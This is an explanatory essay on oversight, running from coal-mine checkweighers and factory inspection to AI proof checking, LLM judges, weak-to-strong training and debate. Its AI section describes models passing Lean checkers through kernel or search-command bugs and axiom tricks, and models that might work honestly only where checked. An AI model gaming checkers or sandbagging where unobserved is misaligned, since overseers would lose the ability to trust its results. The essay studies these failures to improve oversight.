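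In April 1894, the checkweigher at Rosehall colliery complained to two public inspectors that the weigher was leaving out quarters of a hundredweight and that the scale was unfair. He was right about the quarters. H. H. Asquith, then home secretary, said in Hansard that the scale was fair, but that the weigher and checkweigher disagreed about where the balance should stand for a reading. Three days after the second inspector's decision, the colliery gave all its workers notice. The manager would take them back only if they got rid of the checkweigher, who had been "causing disturbances" by bringing in inspectors.

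Asquith thought this was legal but contrary to what Parliament had intended. He told MPs that he knew of no such case in England (Hansard). One MP reasonably pointed out that unions also threatened to strike to stop employers from doing things they had a right to do, but he still supported the bill (Hansard). The right to a checkweigher meant little if the owner could veto every candidate. The new law made it an offence to influence the men's choice through threats, bribes, promises or notice of dismissal (Irish Statute Book, *Penalty for interference with office of check weigher*).

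Smaller gaps remained in the law. Checkweighers had been entitled to test the scale since 1887, but Matthews told MPs in 1891 that owners did not have to supply weights for the test. The *Coal Mines (Weighing of Minerals) Act, 1905* required owners to provide them, along with a desk and a shelter from the weather. One employer had taken down the existing shelter because he was annoyed at having to obey the earlier law. The 1905 law also let the men appoint a deputy, because hewers had no independent record of their coal on days when their checkweigher was ill. By 1905 there were nearly 3,000 checkweighers.

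### Why two partisans could produce a fair figure

The two men at the scale were both biased, but they didn't need to be impartial because each looked for the errors that hurt his own side. Suppose the weighing clerk misreads 20 tubs in 1,000, half in the owner's favour and half in the hewers'. The owner's checker finds four out of five of the errors that cost the owner money and ignores those that cost the hewers money. He corrects 8 errors and leaves 12, 10 of them in the owner's favour. If the hewers' checkweigher is just as good and just as biased, he corrects another 8, which leaves 4 errors, 2 in each direction.

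Deming warned that two inspectors may each rely on the other to do the job. Checkers working for opposing sides have less reason to rely on each other, because each is paid to find the errors the other ignores. Some AI researchers hope to use the same kind of opposition in *debate*, where two models argue before a weaker judge.

The checkers could do this without being able to judge how well a man had cut the coal, because both could read the scale and a public inspector tested it. The checkweigher was often one of the best miners in the district, but he needed that skill mainly to estimate how much stone was in the coal.

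The arrangement also protected employers. According to the 1919 debate, the chairman of the South Wales tinplate makers' association said he would welcome a checkweigher because his firm had just lost 400 boxes of plates. Several MPs who had been checkweighers said weighing now caused hardly any trouble. They were promoting the system, but some former managers and colliery investors agreed with them. One investor, Sir William Tomlinson, had found that a colliery he invested in had no checkweighers, and had pressed for the men to have them. Nobody seems to have measured how much the system changed anyone's pay.

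### Ingots, ships and wagons

Steelworkers had been asking for the same right since 1893, and dockers later joined them. Both groups got it in the *Checkweighing in Various Industries Act, 1919* (Irish Statute Book, 1919), which also covered cement and lime works and chalk and limestone quarries. Employers worried that a checkweigher in a steelworks would learn their trade secrets, so under the Act he could be imprisoned for up to six months for revealing them.

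Many of these employers did not weigh the work. Some quarries, for example, estimated the weight of stone from the size of the wagon. The law let the men choose one wagon to be weighed full and empty, and the result applied to every wagon. The men would choose the biggest, but the employer could protect himself by sorting the wagons into classes, so that the men chose one from each. The estimate could then be roughly right even if both sides acted only in their own interest.

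Dockers had to rely on their employer's statement of how much cargo they had moved. In Aberdeen in the 1890s, their union learned from Custom House records that an employer had underpaid one gang by £114, and it recovered the money. These records were useful because the employer had not written them for the dockers. The 1919 law gave dockers' representatives access to the documents behind the employer's figure.

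Workers were not always paid for the full weight, even when it was measured accurately. At one steelworks, union officials weighed an ingot in front of the employer and found that it came to 15½ hundredweight. The employer refused to pay for the full weight until a competitor across the road, who paid for only 14½ hundredweight from the same mould, did the same. The union had to threaten a strike.

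### Where two checkers were not enough

Two men at the scale could not see stone in the middle of a full tub or tell whether the hewer had propped his roof. Even visible stone was harder to judge than the weight of the tub, because they had to estimate how much it weighed. In 1893 miners at two pits at Orbiston, in Lanarkshire, complained of unfair deductions that had begun after they appointed checkweighers. Hansard records only that an inspector was looking into it. If the miners were right, the owners had stopped understating the weight, which a checkweigher could disprove, and were instead overstating the stone, where he had only his own estimate to set against theirs.

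The two sides could also strike a deal. The missing quarters at Rosehall were part of an old custom, under which the owner kept the odd weight and did not enforce deductions for dirt. If a tub is equally likely to have zero, one, two or three odd quarters, the hewer loses an average of 42 pounds of coal per tub. He gains from the custom only if he sends up more dirt than that. The checkweigher called in the inspectors without consulting the miners, some of whom may have preferred to keep the custom.

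Landowners could also lose from such a deal. They often received a royalty on every ton taken from under their land, so a record that left out the odd quarters may also have understated the royalty. One speaker in 1919 had heard that the royalty owner would have gained financially by keeping the checkweigher on if the men could not afford him.

A checkweigher could also come to depend on the owner. A former colliery manager in Scotland told the same debate that when his pit was running out of coal, the men could no longer afford their checkweigher. The manager liked the man, so he paid him for "a little work" and the miners made up the rest of his wage. This was probably kind, and the manager reported no trouble, but a checkweigher who relied on management for part of his wage would have had good reason to avoid disputes. The newspaper report *Mine Board Decides* describes a conciliation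 board's ruling in the Pennsylvania anthracite fields. The miners could elect and pay a man to check deductions, but the employer would appoint him, and the headline said he "must suit employers".

British owners more often complained that the checkweigher was too independent. He was frequently also a union official, and his job was safer than any other miner's. In a 1909 debate, recorded in Hansard as *Coal Mines Checkweighers Bill*, the MP E. H. Carlile described a 1901 case from Wigan. The pit had reached a thicker part of the seam, and the owners put two men to work there to find out what the new price per ton should be. The checkweigher told the men they were doing wrong, and had one of them woken at home after a night shift to hear it. Magistrates removed the checkweigher from his post.

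Courts had also removed a checkweigher who presided at union meetings away from the colliery. Llewellyn Atherley-Jones, another MP, thought this unjust, since the ordinary law could punish any checkweigher who intimidated people. He argued that miners elected checkweighers to union posts because the owner could not sack them. The owners had a reasonable complaint about the man at Wigan, whose visit had nothing to do with weighing coal. But a checkweigher who had to worry about the owner's opinion of his politics would have been easier to influence at the scales.

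## Did factories do better by relying less on inspectors?

Coal owners and miners each kept a man at the scales because neither side trusted the other. In the twentieth century, some quality engineers argued that manufacturers relied too much on checkers of every kind and would do better to make bad work less likely.

Deming, who had warned that two inspectors could be less reliable than one, made the point at his seminars with a box of beads, about a fifth of them red and the rest white. Volunteers took turns dipping a paddle with 50 holes into the box, and each red bead they drew counted as a defect. Two inspectors counted the red beads separately, and a chief inspector compared their figures. Deming played the manager, praising volunteers who drew few red beads and scolding those who drew many.

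Even perfect counting by the inspectors would not have changed the next paddleful, because the beads in the box stayed the same. A paddle holds ten red beads on average, and by chance alone about 95 per cent of paddles hold between 5 and 15. A volunteer who drew 6 had therefore worked no better than one who drew 14. Deming thought many managers blamed workers for faults that came from materials, machines and instructions, which only managers could change.

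Final inspection also finds faults late. By the time an inspector at the end of a car assembly line notices a bad weld, other workers may have built a dashboard over it, and the machine that made it may have made hundreds more.

Deming did not want to abolish inspection altogether. For parts of steady quality, he gave a simple rule, which is to inspect every part if

share of bad parts > cost of checking one part ÷ cost of letting a bad part through,

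and otherwise to inspect none. If a check costs $1 and a bad part costs $40 later on, checking is worthwhile only when more than 2.5 per cent of parts are bad. A factory that improves its machines until only 1 per cent are bad can stop checking. But the rule assumes that the share of bad parts does not depend on the checking. If workers gain by skimping, as in the inspection games, the share may not stay at 1 per cent for long after the inspectors leave.

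### Finding the cause early

Walter Shewhart, a physicist who worked on quality for the Bell telephone companies, drew the first *control chart* in 1924. Suppose a lathe turns shafts that should be 10.00 mm across, with anything from 9.98 to 10.02 mm allowed by the specification. The diameters have a standard deviation of 0.004 mm. Every hour the machinist measures four shafts and plots their average. These averages vary half as much as single shafts, with a standard deviation of 0.002 mm, so nearly all of them fall within 0.006 mm, or three standard deviations, of 10.00 while the lathe is running normally. The machinist draws lines at 9.994 and 10.006 and looks for a cause when a point falls outside them.

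Now the tool wears, and the shafts average 10.008 mm. Only about one shaft in 740 is over 10.02 mm, so an inspector who checked every finished shaft would find almost nothing wrong. But each hourly average has an 84 per cent chance of being above the upper line, so the machinist will probably change the tool within an hour or two, before it has made more than a few bad shafts. She will also get a false alarm about once in 370 samples. When an average falls between the lines, she leaves the lathe alone, because adjusting it after every small deviation would make the shafts vary more.

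A manager who has never used a lathe can read such a chart, but he still has to trust the measurements. The inspector who kept his figures below 10 per cent to protect 300 jobs could have drawn a reassuring chart from those figures.

Shigeo Shingo, a Japanese engineer who worked with Toyota, objected that sampling lets some defects through. He wanted someone to check every piece, and thought the next worker could often do it with the least extra effort, since she had to pick the piece up anyway. In his *successive checks*, each worker inspects the previous worker's work before starting her own.

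Successive checks work best if the piece reaches the next worker soon. Suppose a press that makes 500 car doors a day starts to tear the metal. If the doors wait in a warehouse for fifteen working days before anyone hangs one on a car, the press will have made 7,500 torn doors by then. If they wait two days, it will have made 1,000.

The next worker also needs a reason to report what she finds. The aircraft plant's wing assemblers found misaligned nuts all the time, but tapping one was much quicker than reporting it.

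Shingo is best known for *poka-yoke*, or mistake-proofing, which means arranging the work so that an error is impossible or at least obvious. In 1961 he visited a factory where workers assembling a small switch sometimes left out one of the two springs under its buttons. Shingo had them put two springs in a dish before starting each switch. If a spring was still in the dish at the end, the switch was missing one.

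The dish costs almost nothing, and a supervisor who can't assemble a switch can see whether it is empty. But it only guards against forgetfulness. A worker who wanted to save time could defeat it by tipping the spare spring back into the box. Somebody also has to foresee a mistake before designing a device against it.

### The old workforce at Fremont

In 1982 General Motors closed its car plant in Fremont, California, which was among the company's worst for quality and productivity. On a typical day a fifth to a quarter of the workers were absent, and the workforce had more than 700 unresolved grievances. Two years later the plant reopened as New United Motor Manufacturing, or NUMMI, a joint venture in which Toyota ran the factory. Adler (1992), in *The ‘Learning Bureaucracy’*, reports that about 85 per cent of the first 2,200 hourly workers had worked at the old plant, and that the whole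 union leadership came back too.

NUMMI's stamping department, which pressed sheet steel into doors and hoods, had no inspectors on the production line. Workers checked and repaired the parts themselves as they came off. The department's manager said it scrapped 0.2 per cent of its output, compared with 3 or 4 per cent at a typical GM plant. But nine people still made periodic checks in that department, others checked every welded car body, and GM audited the plant's quality each quarter.

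On the assembly line, any worker who saw a fault could pull a cord. The team leader came over, and if they solved the problem before the next car arrived, they pulled the cord again and the line kept moving. Otherwise it stopped. The head of manufacturing estimated that workers pulled the cord about 100 times a day and that the line stood still for about 30 minutes per shift. The line made roughly a car a minute, so the stoppages meant about 30 fewer cars per shift.

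A worker will not keep stopping the line unless she believes her managers want her to. Bob Silva, a team leader who belonged to the union's dissident faction, complained that some supervisors ran over and restarted the line without staying to find out what was wrong. He guessed that people above the supervisors were adding up the downtime and pressuring them. Adler's later interviews suggested that this problem was temporary.

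NUMMI's cars were much better than the old plant's. On the *Consumer Reports* reliability index, they scored 3.6 to 3.8, compared with 2.6 to 3.0 for the old plant's cars and 3.8 to 4.0 for those from Takaoka, the Toyota plant in Japan that NUMMI copied. In 1989 buyers reported 117 problems per 100 NUMMI cars in the first 90 days, while the industry average was 151. NUMMI also needed about 21 hours of labour per car, compared with 43 at the old plant.

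### Was it the system?

One objection is that NUMMI was building a better car. Its Chevrolet Nova was a renamed Toyota Corolla, and Toyota had already fixed most of the problems in making it. Adler replies that NUMMI's results came so close to Takaoka's that the design cannot be the whole explanation. This reply is weak because Takaoka had both Toyota's designs and its production system, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

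After NUMMI introduced a new model with parts from several new suppliers, problems rose to 145 per 100 cars in 1990, slightly worse than the industry average of 142. A year later they were back to 117. The plant had much the same workers and the same system throughout, so its quality must have depended quite heavily on the car and its parts.

Fear of another closure may also have helped. Forty per cent of the workers who lost their jobs at the old plant were still unemployed at the end of 1983, and those who found work in other industries took pay cuts averaging about 40 per cent. Carlos Romero, an assembly worker, said managers constantly reminded people that the plant could close again. George Nano, who chaired the union's bargaining committee, agreed that the closure had made workers more receptive. But he pointed out that many other plants had closed without a similar improvement in quality,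 because their managers had not changed how they ran things.

Adler gives little weight to the possibility that NUMMI did better because it hired only the best of the old workforce. Applicants went through three days of tests, but most were eventually hired, including well-known militants.

NUMMI's promise to avoid layoffs probably mattered more than its tests. When poor sales in 1987 left the plant with 264 more workers than it needed, it kept them on and gave them training or other work. Workers there timed one another with stopwatches to find the best way of doing a job. Donald Roy's fellow drill operators would have been foolish to do that, because the company would have cut their piece rate. At NUMMI, nobody lost wages or a job because of a faster method, but a worker whose idea let the company do without one job, saving about $50,000 a year, received only about $70.

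The system was hard on workers in other ways. With so little stock between teams, a small problem in one team quickly put pressure on the next. Silva said people then turned on each other, or pushed themselves so hard to meet their team's expectations that they got hurt. He also thought managers used job rotation to avoid fixing the most exhausting jobs, since nobody had to do one all day.

### Making the worker pay for defects

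Safelite, the largest installer of car windows in the United States, moved its installers from hourly wages to a piece rate in 1994 and 1995 (Lazear 1996, *Performance Pay and Productivity*). They then earned about $20 per window, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour.

The company made the change in stages over 18 months, so Lazear could compare the same people under both systems while allowing for season and general trends. He had 19 months of records on 3,707 installers. Output per worker rose by about 36 per cent. A given installer fitted about 20 per cent more windows after the change, and much of the rest came from changes in who stayed and who joined. Lazear's published version, also called *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000), gives the total increase as 44 per cent. The two figures may differ mostly because he estimated the effect in logarithms, and 0.36 on that scale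 is an increase of about 43 per cent.

A piece rate gives installers a reason to hurry. But at Safelite, most badly installed windshields soon broke, and the company's computers recorded who had installed each one. The installer then had to buy new glass and replace the windshield without pay before taking on more paid work.

Suppose a shortcut saves an installer 15 minutes, worth $3 to him, but if the windshield breaks he has to spend two hours and $100 on glass to replace it, a total of $124. The shortcut leaves him worse off on average if it raises the chance of a breakage by more than about 2.4 percentage points. Safelite does not need an inspector to watch him, because the customer will complain. But if the company traced only one breakage in ten to the right person, the shortcut would leave him worse off only if it raised the chance by more than about 24 points.

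Safelite also used a variant that relied on other installers. When a customer complained, the company assigned the unpaid repair to a randomly chosen installer in the same shop. In a shop of ten, the installer responsible had only a one in ten chance of getting it. But everyone knew who had done the original job, and if an installer caused too many repairs, his colleagues pressured him to improve or resign.

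The 1996 paper gives no defect rates, so it does not show how well either rule protected quality. The rules can also be unfair, because an installer who gets a flawed sheet of glass may have to pay for someone else's mistake, much as Deming's volunteers were blamed for their red beads. The rules also do little about faults that take years to appear. A badly glued windshield may stay in place until the car crashes, and by then the installer may have left the company.

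### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a panel nearly five feet high blew out of a three-month-old Boeing 737 about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. The panel was a *door plug*, which fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Four bolts should have kept it from sliding upwards. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, found that the bolts were already missing when Boeing delivered the plane.

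The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the separation to five damaged rivets next to the plug. Spirit AeroSystems had supplied the fuselage with the rivets already damaged, so its contractors at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had to fix them. On 6 September 2023 a Spirit mechanic and a Spirit inspector recorded that the rivets had been replaced. Boeing's own inspectors reported the same day that someone had "just painted over" them. Spirit later said the mechanic had confused the plane with another one. Boeing's inspectors, who were from outside the firm that did the work, had caught the false record by looking at the rivets.

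To replace the rivets, someone had to open the plug and take out the bolts. Boeing's rules required a "removal record", which would have listed the steps for closing the plug and required an inspection at the end, but nobody created the record. The plug was open by the morning of 18 September, when the one worker who usually did this job was on leave. Somebody closed it the following evening, when no one from the door team was on duty.

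No inspector checked the plug, because nothing in the records said that anyone had opened it. On 20 September an inspector signed off the rivet job, but she only checked that the paperwork was complete. By then interior panels covered the plug. She lacked information, much as the Navy's inspectors at Homestead had, but the NTSB treated the missing bolts as a human lapse, not a deception.

The methods that are supposed to make inspectors less necessary failed too. The plane kept moving down the line while it waited for its rivets, and other workers fitted insulation and seats around the gap. Employees discussing the interior by text message sent a photograph of the closed plug with three of the bolts visibly missing. Presumably nobody realized what it showed. A check by the next worker is not much use if she doesn't know what the finished job should look like. The written instructions on removing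 parts ran to more than 50 pages. Boeing had revised them 11 times in ten years, and they still listed more cases where a record was unnecessary than where one was required.

Feedback was slow as well. The plug moved up by fractions of an inch over about three months of flights before it came out. Boeing kept its factory's security video for only 30 days, so it was gone by then. None of the workers who gave statements said they knew who had opened or closed the plug. Michigan Public (2025) reported that investigators never found the bolts, any one of which could have prevented the accident.

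### What the investigation did not settle

Critics have blamed the accident on cuts to inspection and on pressure to build planes faster. Before the accident, Boeing had moved to have mechanics verify some of their own work instead of having a second person inspect it, and its machinists' union had objected. The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention this change. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight, and listed weak supervision by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the government's aviation regulator, as a contributing factor. Boeing's rules still required an inspector to check the plug. With more inspectors on the factory floor, one of them might have noticed the missing bolts, but nobody has established that.

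The evidence about pressure is also thin. Several workers told investigators that it existed, though most did not consider it excessive. The NTSB planned to survey Boeing's workforce in October 2024, but a seven-week strike began shortly before. The agency then dropped the survey because the answers would no longer have described conditions in September 2023, and concluded that it could not judge whether pressure had played a part. One board member, Michael Graham, doubted that Boeing's systems would have prevented a similar accident even with the right paperwork, but the board made no such finding.

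One of the door team's leads said he felt at risk of reprisal as the company tried to find out who had opened the plug. That risk would have given anyone who knew a good reason to keep quiet. Safelite could punish installers without losing much information, because it could tell who was at fault from a broken windshield, whether or not the installer confessed. When a fault is easy to hide and slow to appear, the threat of punishment may mainly lead people to hide it.

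### How much inspection is enough?

NUMMI and Safelite both managed with little formal inspection. NUMMI's workers could report a fault without losing pay or endangering a colleague's job, and Safelite's installers lost money if they left a fault in their work. Both companies usually learned of faults soon enough to trace their source. Neither relied entirely on workers' accounts of their own work, since NUMMI also had auditors and Safelite also heard from customers.

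The outside check can be small if it is meant to find out whether the workers' own checks still work. Suppose an auditor examines 100 finished parts a day. If the workers let through one bad part in 1,000, she has about a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one on a given day. If they become careless and let through 30 in 1,000, her chance rises to 95 per cent, so she will almost certainly notice within a day or two.

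But a small sample would probably have missed the faulty door plug. After the accident, airlines inspected nearly all of the other 170 planes of that model covered by the FAA's order and found the bolts in place on every plane they checked. When a fault is that rare and could kill everyone on board, somebody or something has to check every plane.

Boeing has since added inspections at nine critical points in building the 737. It also no longer moves planes to the next position with important work unfinished unless someone has first assessed the risk. With Spirit, it redesigned the plug in keeping with Shingo's methods. In the new design, the bolts hang from cords when someone takes them out, so anyone can see they are not in their holes. Two extra catches hold the plug down even without the bolts, and workers cannot fit the interior panels until the catches are engaged. In May 2025, Boeing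 still needed the FAA's approval for the design and expected to start building it into new planes in 2026.

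## What happens when weaker overseers check stronger AI systems?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results that its AI had produced. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as finding the best answer. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had been working towards a proof for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the messages she sent that night to Aaronson, her husband. She found the proof paper impossible to read without AI help. Many of its citations were irrelevant, and it relied on a bizarre construction unlike the ones she knew. She eventually asked an OpenAI model to piece together claims scattered through the text.

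She was one of the people best qualified to check this proof, but she could not do it by reading. There was still good reason to believe the proof because a computer program had checked it.

### Proofs that a program can check

Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician or an AI model writes a theorem in Lean's language, then a proof in very small steps. A part of Lean called the *kernel* accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. Like a plug gauge, the kernel can check work it could not have produced.

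Writing proofs this way used to be slow. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of code. By November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

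Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading the proof at one line a second, without sleeping, would take more than six months. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. Formal checking has also found mistakes that human referees missed. When the company Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, it found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers.

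Lean itself can have faults. Aaronson mentions past kernel bugs that let it accept proofs of 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a similar problem on a small scale. A bug in older versions of Lean let a search command report success although the kernel had not properly checked the proof, and at least three proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes Lean code, got through this way. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training that rewards a model for whatever the checker accepts also rewards it for finding the checker's mistakes.

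A cruder trick is to add the theorem to the file as an axiom and then cite it. Lean accepts this because the conclusion does follow from the axiom, so Lean's users have written a stricter checker that permits only a short list of axioms. *ProofVMM* (2026), a proposal for auditing Lean proofs, lists another safeguard, running the proof through an independent kernel. The same bug is less likely to be in both kernels.

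### Is it the right theorem?

Lean can't check whether the statement it verified is the one people care about. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that when *n* is at least 3, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ. A Lean version about all "natural numbers" would be false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

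This slip is fairly harmless, since nobody will be able to prove a false statement. Slips that make a theorem easier to prove are worse. A theorem about whole numbers that are both odd and divisible by four is true whatever it says about them, because there are none. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found such a case in a set of test problems, where a mistranslated condition made the assumptions contradict each other. Lean's conventions can also mislead a newcomer. Among natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero gives zero.

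Sometimes the Lean code doesn't contain the main theorem. Buzzard reports that this is true of about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with code. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does.

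An expert can usually check a short statement in a minute, but some are much longer. The file that states the classification of finite simple groups depends on more than 250,000 lines written by AI, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom had proved it.

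This argument is better than it sounds. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a wrong definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But the argument doesn't rule out a definition that lets too much onto the list, because that would only make the theorem easier to prove.

An overseer can also lack the computing power to run a check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and it lent him time on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The inspector was then relying on equipment that belonged to the company he was inspecting. There is no sign that anything was wrong with the machine, but a second group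 could remove that dependence by running the check on its own hardware.

A Lean certificate is also weak evidence that the written proof that comes with it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can "blow up". They conclude that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still true if the Lean statement expresses it correctly, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the written proof can't assume that Lean has checked it.

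Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem, so no automatic translator can be perfect. The proof is much less useful for predicting how often a good translator will make mistakes on ordinary papers. Similarly, programmers can work out that most of their programs finish, even though the halting problem has no general solution.

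### Tests with the wrong answers

Developers often measure AI models with large sets of problems that a program can mark, but the marks are unreliable if the problems are faulty. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five sets of Lean problems and their later versions, about 10,000 problems altogether. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases they proved that something was wrong. These totals count some faults more than once because the same problem appears in several versions.

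One problem is to prove that the whole-number solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* satisfy *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. But *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 solve the equation and make the left side of the formula √3, which is not a whole-number power of 2 + √3. The formula has *x* and *u* swapped, so even a perfect prover would fail. If missing or contradictory conditions make a problem trivial, a mediocre prover could pass it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that such faults raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

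Software tests have had the same trouble. SWE-bench Verified was for some time a leading benchmark of coding ability. Models had to fix real faults in programs, and a set of tests checked whether the fixes worked. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Those tests required something that the problem did not, much as the tolerances on Springfield's drawings were tighter than the rifle needed.

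### An older judge and better translators

AI models increasingly judge whether a Lean statement means the same as the original sentence. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works, using AI translations into Lean of 227 statements from university textbooks. Two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked each translation out of ten for faithfulness. A translation passed if Lean could process it and both judges gave it at least nine.

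The researchers' own system, which could search Lean's library and try again when Lean reported an error, produced valid Lean for 87.2 per cent of the statements, but only 57.7 per cent also passed the judges. Three people reviewed all 67 valid translations that the judges had rejected, and a majority agreed with the judges on 54. Feedback from Lean helped the system produce far more valid code, but the system could also fix an error by changing the theorem, and nearly half of the improvement came from translations that the judges rejected.

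The judges had done well so far. Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 mark translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 accepted 83 per cent of the statements for each model, compared with 21 per cent for its own translations. It also rejected 54 of the newer models' valid translations, but a later review found real translation errors in only 4 of them.

Most of the judge's rejections were mistakes because there was little left to reject, as happened with the factory inspector once bad pieces became rare. The judge had not necessarily become worse. If a developer ranked the newer models by GPT-5.2's verdicts, the ranking would mainly reflect the judge's errors. Training the models on those verdicts would penalize them for correct work.

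Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did the later review, which is a complication because Claude Opus 5.5 had written half of the translations in question. Zhang and colleagues had first checked this pair against people on 69 other rejections, where it did about as well as a human reviewer. Lean proofs also showed that in nine cases a translation GPT-5.2 had marked down was equivalent to one it had marked differently. These checks make the result fairly credible, but human review of the 54 rejections would be better.

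### Learning from a weaker teacher

Besides checking finished work, an overseer makes judgements that developers use to train the model. Developers want the model to become better than the judgements it learned from. Burns and colleagues tested whether this is possible, using 2023 models from the GPT-4 family.

They first trained a small model on a task with correct answers. The small model then labelled new examples, making many mistakes, and they trained a large model on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do. They called their measure the *performance gap recovered*:

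(result − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak).

Here "weak" is the small model's score, "result" is the large model's score after learning from the small model, and "ceiling" is the large model's score after learning from correct answers. If these are 60, 72 and 80, the large model has recovered (72 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 60 per cent, of the gap between weak and ceiling. If it had only copied the small model's answers, it would have scored 60 and recovered none of the gap.

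A large model trained on a small model's labels can outperform the small model because it already has most of the ability it needs. For example, a small model might label film reviews as favourable or unfavourable and get one in five wrong at random. The large model can't predict which labels will be wrong, so the simplest pattern for it to learn is the correct one. But if the small model always misreads sarcasm, its mistakes form a pattern that the large model may also learn.

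Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on 22 language tasks using labels from a far smaller model, at the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between its teacher's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. The researchers then also rewarded GPT-4 for sticking to answers it was confident about, even when the teacher's label disagreed. With the weakest teacher, this raised the typical recovery from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. The change helped less, or did slight harm, when teacher and student were close in ability.

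Results were worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, the smallest teachers were almost useless, and with any given teacher, stronger students recovered less of the gap. Training in stages, with each model teaching one only somewhat larger, helped. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to what overseers of AI systems do. They usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20. At 10 per cent, a student whose teacher scored 60 per cent and whose ceiling was 80 per cent would score 62 per cent.

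Much of the later work has tried to avoid learning from bad labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has the strong model identify which questions need a weak label. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, students of weak teachers consistently did worse than students that learned from correct answers. Its method estimates which of the teacher's labels to trust, and the paper calls the result "near-lossless", meaning that the gap almost disappears.

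That is a large improvement on 2023, but it comes from tasks where the researchers had the correct answers, which they used to train the weak teacher and to check whether the method worked. People who oversee a model on problems they can't solve won't have those answers for either purpose. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* adds that its strong and weak models differed only in size, whereas future models may also differ from their overseers in how they reason and plan.

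Ansh suggests a way around this on the forum LessWrong. People could train a model on hard problems in fields where they can check the answers well, instead of training it on easy problems and hoping it copes with hard ones. They would then hope that good work carries over to fields where they can't check well. Cryptography, for example, might be as hard as AI safety research, but people have much more practice judging it. Ansh also raises the worry that a model might recognize which field it was in and do honest work only where someone could check.

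By 2026, models were also doing some of this training themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to stop ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deceiving or flattering users. With only about 2,400 training examples, the result came close to the version Anthropic had released. Sonnet is the smaller line of models, but this one was from a newer generation, so it is not clear that a weaker model was training a stronger one. The paper covers only failures already described well enough to measure. It also suggests that such agents might not need guidance from experienced human researchers.

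### Giving the overseer some help

Ansh distinguishes two ways to deal with weak supervision. One helps a strong model learn the right lesson from poor labels. The other strengthens the overseer, often with help from the model it oversees. *Debate* is the best-known version of the second approach.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes one design, using science questions. Two models debate each proposed answer for several rounds, one arguing that it is right and the other that it is wrong. A weak model then reads both final arguments and decides whether the answer is correct, and its decisions become the labels for training a strong model. The hope is that a false argument is easier to attack than to defend, so that a judge who couldn't have found the flaw can recognize it once another model points it out.

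Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested both people and models as judges of debates. The debaters had read a long story and the judges had not, so the judges' weakness was a lack of information. Without any help, human judges chose the right one of two answers 60 per cent of the time and model judges 48 per cent, about the same as guessing. After reading a debate, people were right 88 per cent of the time and models 76 per cent.

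A program gave the judges an important advantage by marking which of the debaters' quotations really came from the story, so a debater could not invent evidence. Similarly, the two weighers at a coal mine could both read the same scale.

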